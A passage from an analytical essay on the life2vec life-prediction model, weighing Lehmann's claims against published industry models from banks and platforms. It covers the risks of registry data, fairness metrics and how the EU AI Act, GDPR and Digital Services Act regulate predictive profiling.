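Lehmann told Scientific American that he is comfortable with the project partly because "I trust the Danish government". He would not feel comfortable building such a model in the United States, which had no federal data privacy law when the magazine ran the article, as it noted. There were federal rules for particular areas, such as medical records, but no general law comparable to the GDPR.

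The weakness of this argument is that trust in today's government does not limit what a later one can do. Registry data lasts for decades, and a future parliament could want to use it for purposes that nobody mentioned when the state collected it. Denmark has already made exceptions through two laws that oblige Statistics Denmark to hand over data for administrative purposes. One concerns employers' contributions to a training fund. The other, from December 2020, concerns a right to early retirement, for which the authorities need to know how long a person has worked. In both cases, Statistics Denmark pointed out that this conflicted with the purpose limits in data protection law, but the obligations took effect anyway.

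These two exceptions show that lawmakers can let statistical data be used as evidence in decisions about individuals, even when the statistical office objects. Neither exception is sinister, and the second helps people claim a benefit.

Lehmann's position rests on legal and technical safeguards as well as goodwill. The GDPR and the EU regulation on statistics take precedence over Danish law, so the Danish parliament cannot simply repeal them. Officials who disclose confidential information commit a crime, and logs can help to show who had access. These safeguards make it harder for an official or a researcher to misuse the data secretly. They offer less protection against a government that changes the law openly, because the new use would be legal under national rules and the logs would show nothing improper. Someone would have to challenge the law itself, probably in court, which could take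 years.

Deleting life2vec would not remove this risk, because the state would still have the registers and could train a similar model using the published code.

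## Technology companies, public research and the call for regulation

Statistics Denmark controls access to life2vec, but it has no control over models that companies build from their own customers' data. Lehmann argues that companies hold detailed records of how people behave and probably already use them to build predictors like life2vec, which nobody outside the companies can examine. He therefore wants university researchers to build one openly, so that people can see what it can do and society can decide which uses to allow.

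### How firmly Lehmann makes the claim

Few people dispute that companies hold the data. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, says the big technology companies gather data on almost every aspect of life. The claim that they already build similar predictors is harder to check, and sources word it differently.

In the DTU press release of 18 December 2023, Brixen's *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), Lehmann states as fact that tech companies already use similar technologies to predict "life events and human behaviour". He also says they profile people "extremely accurately" to influence them. The Social Complexity Lab is just as firm in its Q&A, last edited six days later, which names Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies that have reasons to collect so much data.

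Lehmann has said that technology companies are already building models that predict human lives. In an AFP interview, which The Japan Times (2024) ran on 22 March 2024, he says that companies "can also build models like this" and then that they are building them, according to the version published by The Local. Northeastern University's article quotes him as saying that "detailed prediction about human lives is already happening". The word "likely" comes from journalists' paraphrases. The Northeastern article says that major tech companies have "likely" been creating such algorithms for years, and Scientific American reports his view that equally invasive tools are "likely already out there".

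He is more careful about what the predictions are for. According to the Q&A, companies mostly want to keep people looking at screens or sell them products, though this "will likely change". He told AFP that the purpose was "hopefully for now" advertising. He gives no example in these statements of a company that forecasts its users' health, income or death. Savcisens and colleagues only hint at such work in the life2vec article, where they write that, for lack of data, nobody "outside industry" had applied transformers to socio-economic data of several kinds.

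### What companies have published

Companies have documented how they profile people for advertising and engagement. *PinFM* (2025) describes a transformer that Pinterest trained on years of user activity to improve its recommendations. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes one that the advertising company Teads uses to predict who will click on an advertisement. The Teads model learns from browsing histories, partly by filling in blanks as life2vec does.

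Some banks now make predictions with larger consequences. *PRAGMA* (2026), by Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, presents a model built for Revolut, an online bank. The method is close to life2vec's, with banking events in place of jobs and hospital contacts. The model predicts, among other things, whether a customer will repay a loan and how much the customer will be worth to the bank. Its training data cover 24 billion events from 26 million users, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow. That is eight times as many people as in the life2vec dataset.

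Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses transformers on spending histories to predict who will default on credit. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports a 1.25% improvement in a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. This is three times the gain from a typical new model that makes a significant difference to the business. Nubank has deployed the models to more than 100 million users. Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (2025), predicts sixteen details of a cardholder's next transaction, such as the merchant, city and amount, and detects abnormal behaviour.

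The largest datasets come from platforms that combine payments with other services. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) uses records of payments and app use from 100 million to 2 billion users of a platform such as Alipay. Each user contributes about 2,200 tokens, not far below life2vec's limit of 2,560. But these tokens cover at most nine months, while a life2vec sequence covers up to eight years, so the company has more detail about everyday behaviour but much less about the course of a life.

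These publications support Lehmann's general claim. Companies train similar models on far more people, and predicting who will default means predicting an important event in someone's life. The publications do not show that companies forecast health, income or death from user data. The tasks they report mostly involve money, fraud and clicks. *KuaFu* (2026), which describes a model of shopping behaviour, also lists "user attribute prediction", which could refer to age, income or other attributes.

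Two older cases are more closely related to health. In 2018, Google researchers published a model that used hospital records, not people's searches, to predict deaths in hospital. In 2017, Facebook announced software that scans posts outside the EU for signs of immediate suicide risk, rather than forecasting the course of a person's life.

The lack of published health forecasts is weak evidence that none exist, because a company that predicted its users' illnesses would have good reason not to disclose it. But without published examples, the most alarming version of Lehmann's claim is still a guess. Most of the company papers also appeared after he made the claim. Of the transaction models that *CADENCE* lists, only one, from the fraud-detection company Featurespace, dates from as early as 2023.

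Lehmann's remark to AFP that companies are "not talking about" their models is now out of date, at least for banks and payment companies. But a paper about a model does not let outsiders check the model itself. If Nubank wrongly marks someone as likely to default, that person cannot discover the mistake by reading about the model's average performance.

### The case for building one in public

Publishing a method also makes it available to the organisations the research is meant to warn about, such as insurers. Other researchers have already built on life2vec, as in *Life Sequence Transformer*. *ASCENDgpt* (2025), on predicting heart disease from health records, calls life2vec "particularly influential".

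Lehmann's remarks suggest the reply that the methods were already known. "I didn't do anything all that brilliant", he told Communications of the ACM, and a slide from his August 2025 talk reads "No fancy new methods but draw on a stack of existing tech". Google had published BERT five years before life2vec appeared, so a bank with millions of customers and engineers who knew BERT already had what it needed to build a similar model.

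This reply is weaker for organisations with less data. *LifeSentence* starts from a large language model instead of training a transformer from scratch, and it needed data on only about 65,000 people, a fiftieth of the number in the life2vec dataset. It outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. Many insurers and large employers have records on that many people, although those records are rarely as detailed as the long-running surveys behind LifeSentence. Restricting access to national registers therefore offers less protection than it did in 2023.

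If the methods were old, the benefit of publishing must come from what people learn from the results. Lehmann told Northeastern University that the work is about "getting knowledge instead of just predictions", because people can share knowledge and act on it. For example, to find out what influenced the predictions in the mortality test, Savcisens and colleagues looked for the direction in the model's internal space that best separates, say, managers from other people. They then measured how a shift in that direction changed the prediction, compared with shifts in random directions. High income and a managerial job moved the prediction towards survival, while being male, being a skilled worker or having a psychiatric diagnosis moved it towards death.

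A bank or platform has little reason to publish findings of this kind about its customers. But the life2vec findings were not surprising; Brixen reports that they agree with earlier social science. They are also correlations, so a minister cannot use them to determine whether higher pay would make anyone live longer. So far, the public has learned more from life2vec about how much can be predicted from job and hospital records than about why people die early.

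Lehmann called the project an "open and public counterpoint" to the companies' models, but it is only partly open. Anyone can read the article and the code, but most people cannot run the trained model, so they have to trust the group's account of its performance, much as they would a company's. Still, outsiders can test the method on other data, as the organisers of the Dutch competition on predicting births did.

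The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that researchers developed a disease model with British data and then transferred the model to Denmark without any of that data. They tested its predictions against Danish disease records inside a secure computing environment under the Danish Health Data Authority. This was not an independent audit, because the Danish researchers belonged to the same collaboration, but it shows that a trained model can be shared across borders without the records used to train it. Until life2vec can be shared this way, an outside auditor could examine it on Statistics Denmark's servers.

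Even a fully open life2vec would reveal little about what Meta or Google does. It shows what someone can predict from Danish income and hospital records, but those companies have other data and other aims. Outsiders would need a right to inspect the companies' systems to find out what they predict.

### A debate, rules and audits

Lehmann asks for a public conversation but does not propose a list of permitted uses. He told Northeastern University that the question is which predictions "we want to implement in democratic societies", and added, "I don't have those answers". In Scientific American, he spoke of deciding "what's possible, what's right and what we should leave alone". The Social Complexity Lab expects the discussion to begin mostly among scientists and hopes it will soon spread to the rest of society. In these statements, neither Lehmann nor the lab says who should organise the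 debate or how it should lead to a decision.

A democratic decision might not produce the result Lehmann wants. In the earlier insurance example, the partial forecast lowered the premium for 900 people and raised it fivefold for 100. If everyone voted to lower their own premium, they would allow the forecast by 900 votes to 100. Protecting the 100 would require either solidarity from the majority or rights that a majority cannot easily remove.

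Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a more basic doubt about prediction. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz*, a 2026 podcast by McBrien, Véliz and Patja, she discusses why a healthy democracy requires uncertainty. If she is right, Lehmann's approach of judging each forecast by its use could miss harm that comes from having so many forecasts. His approach is more practical, though, because a parliament can ban a particular use much more easily than it can preserve uncertainty in general.

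The life2vec article is more specific than Lehmann's interviews. Savcisens and colleagues write that the model should be applied in the real world only under regulations that protect individual rights. Before any use in policy, they want it audited for explainability and demographic fairness, meaning whether it treats groups such as men and women fairly. They say the choice of fairness measure depends on the context.

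That choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people in one group will die, and 400 of 10,000 in another. In each group, the model identifies 60% of the people who will die, and a third of the people it flags do die. By those two measures, it treats the groups equally.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 400 |
| Deaths the model flags | 120 | 240 |
| Survivors the model flags | 240 | 480 |
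| Share of survivors flagged | 2.4% | 5.0% |

But a survivor in group B is twice as likely to receive a false alarm. An imperfect model cannot make all three measures equal when the death rates differ. An auditor can calculate the figures, but someone else has to decide which inequality matters most. Missed deaths may matter more if a flag leads to a free health check, while false alarms matter more if it leads to a refused loan.

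### What EU law covers

Savcisens and colleagues expected that the EU's AI Act would "probably soon" require such audits. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI according to its use. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned a few practices outright. The ban on social scoring forbids companies and authorities to rate people over time by their behaviour or their known or predicted traits if the score leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from.

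This ban could affect some insurers. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of an insurer that sets life insurance premiums using unrelated spending data obtained from a bank. The ban probably does not cover every premium based on a model like life2vec, because an insurer using job histories might argue that occupation is relevant to the risk of death.

The Act allows most of the uses that worry Lehmann and his critics but classes them as high-risk. Developers must therefore check their data for bias, document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed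 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing life and health insurance | High-risk | Higher premiums based on a forecast |
| Assessing creditworthiness | High-risk | Refusing a loan because of a forecast |
| Hiring, promotion and dismissal | High-risk | Rejecting an applicant because of a forecast |
| Eligibility for public benefits and health care | High-risk | Forecasts as part of the decision |
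| School admission, grading and placement | High-risk | Forecasts as part of the decision |
| Advertising and recommendations | Usually not high-risk; a ban on seriously harmful manipulation | Most profiling to sell products or hold attention |
| Statistics to inform policy | Not on the high-risk list | Use without an audit under the Act |

The Act therefore allows insurers that meet its conditions to use such forecasts, although Lehmann thinks insurers should never use them. The insurers could not take the data from Statistics Denmark, which forbids such use. The Act also falls short of what the life2vec article expected. The article's example, a model that informs public policy, is not on the high-risk list, and the Act exempts models used only for scientific research. For most high-risk uses, developers check their own compliance and do not need an outside auditor.

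Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a loan or job application would normally be significant enough, but showing someone an advertisement usually would not. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

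A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on that score. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells mortality scores to insurers.

Article 22 does not prevent a company from making a forecast and using it for something less significant, such as choosing which posts to show. Other parts of the GDPR restrict the use of health data, whether collected or inferred, and often require explicit consent. Ignacio Cofone, a professor of AI law at Oxford, doubts that consent gives much protection. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?*, he says that people who click "agree" cannot know what a company will infer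 about them. The inferences also depend on other people's data. TikTok can guess a new user's tastes within minutes because it knows how millions of others behave, so one person's refusal to share data does little to prevent predictions about them.

Cofone wants the law to focus less on how companies collect data and more on what they do with it, which is close to Lehmann's approach. Cofone thinks regulators could start with rarely used principles already in the GDPR, such as fairness. They would not have to wait until December 2027.

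Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, addresses some of the secrecy that Lehmann complains about. It bars online platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, to target advertisements. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. They could use this right to look for the health and income forecasts that Lehmann suspects. The right does not cover banks or insurers, where a forecast can more directly lead to a refused loan or a higher premium.
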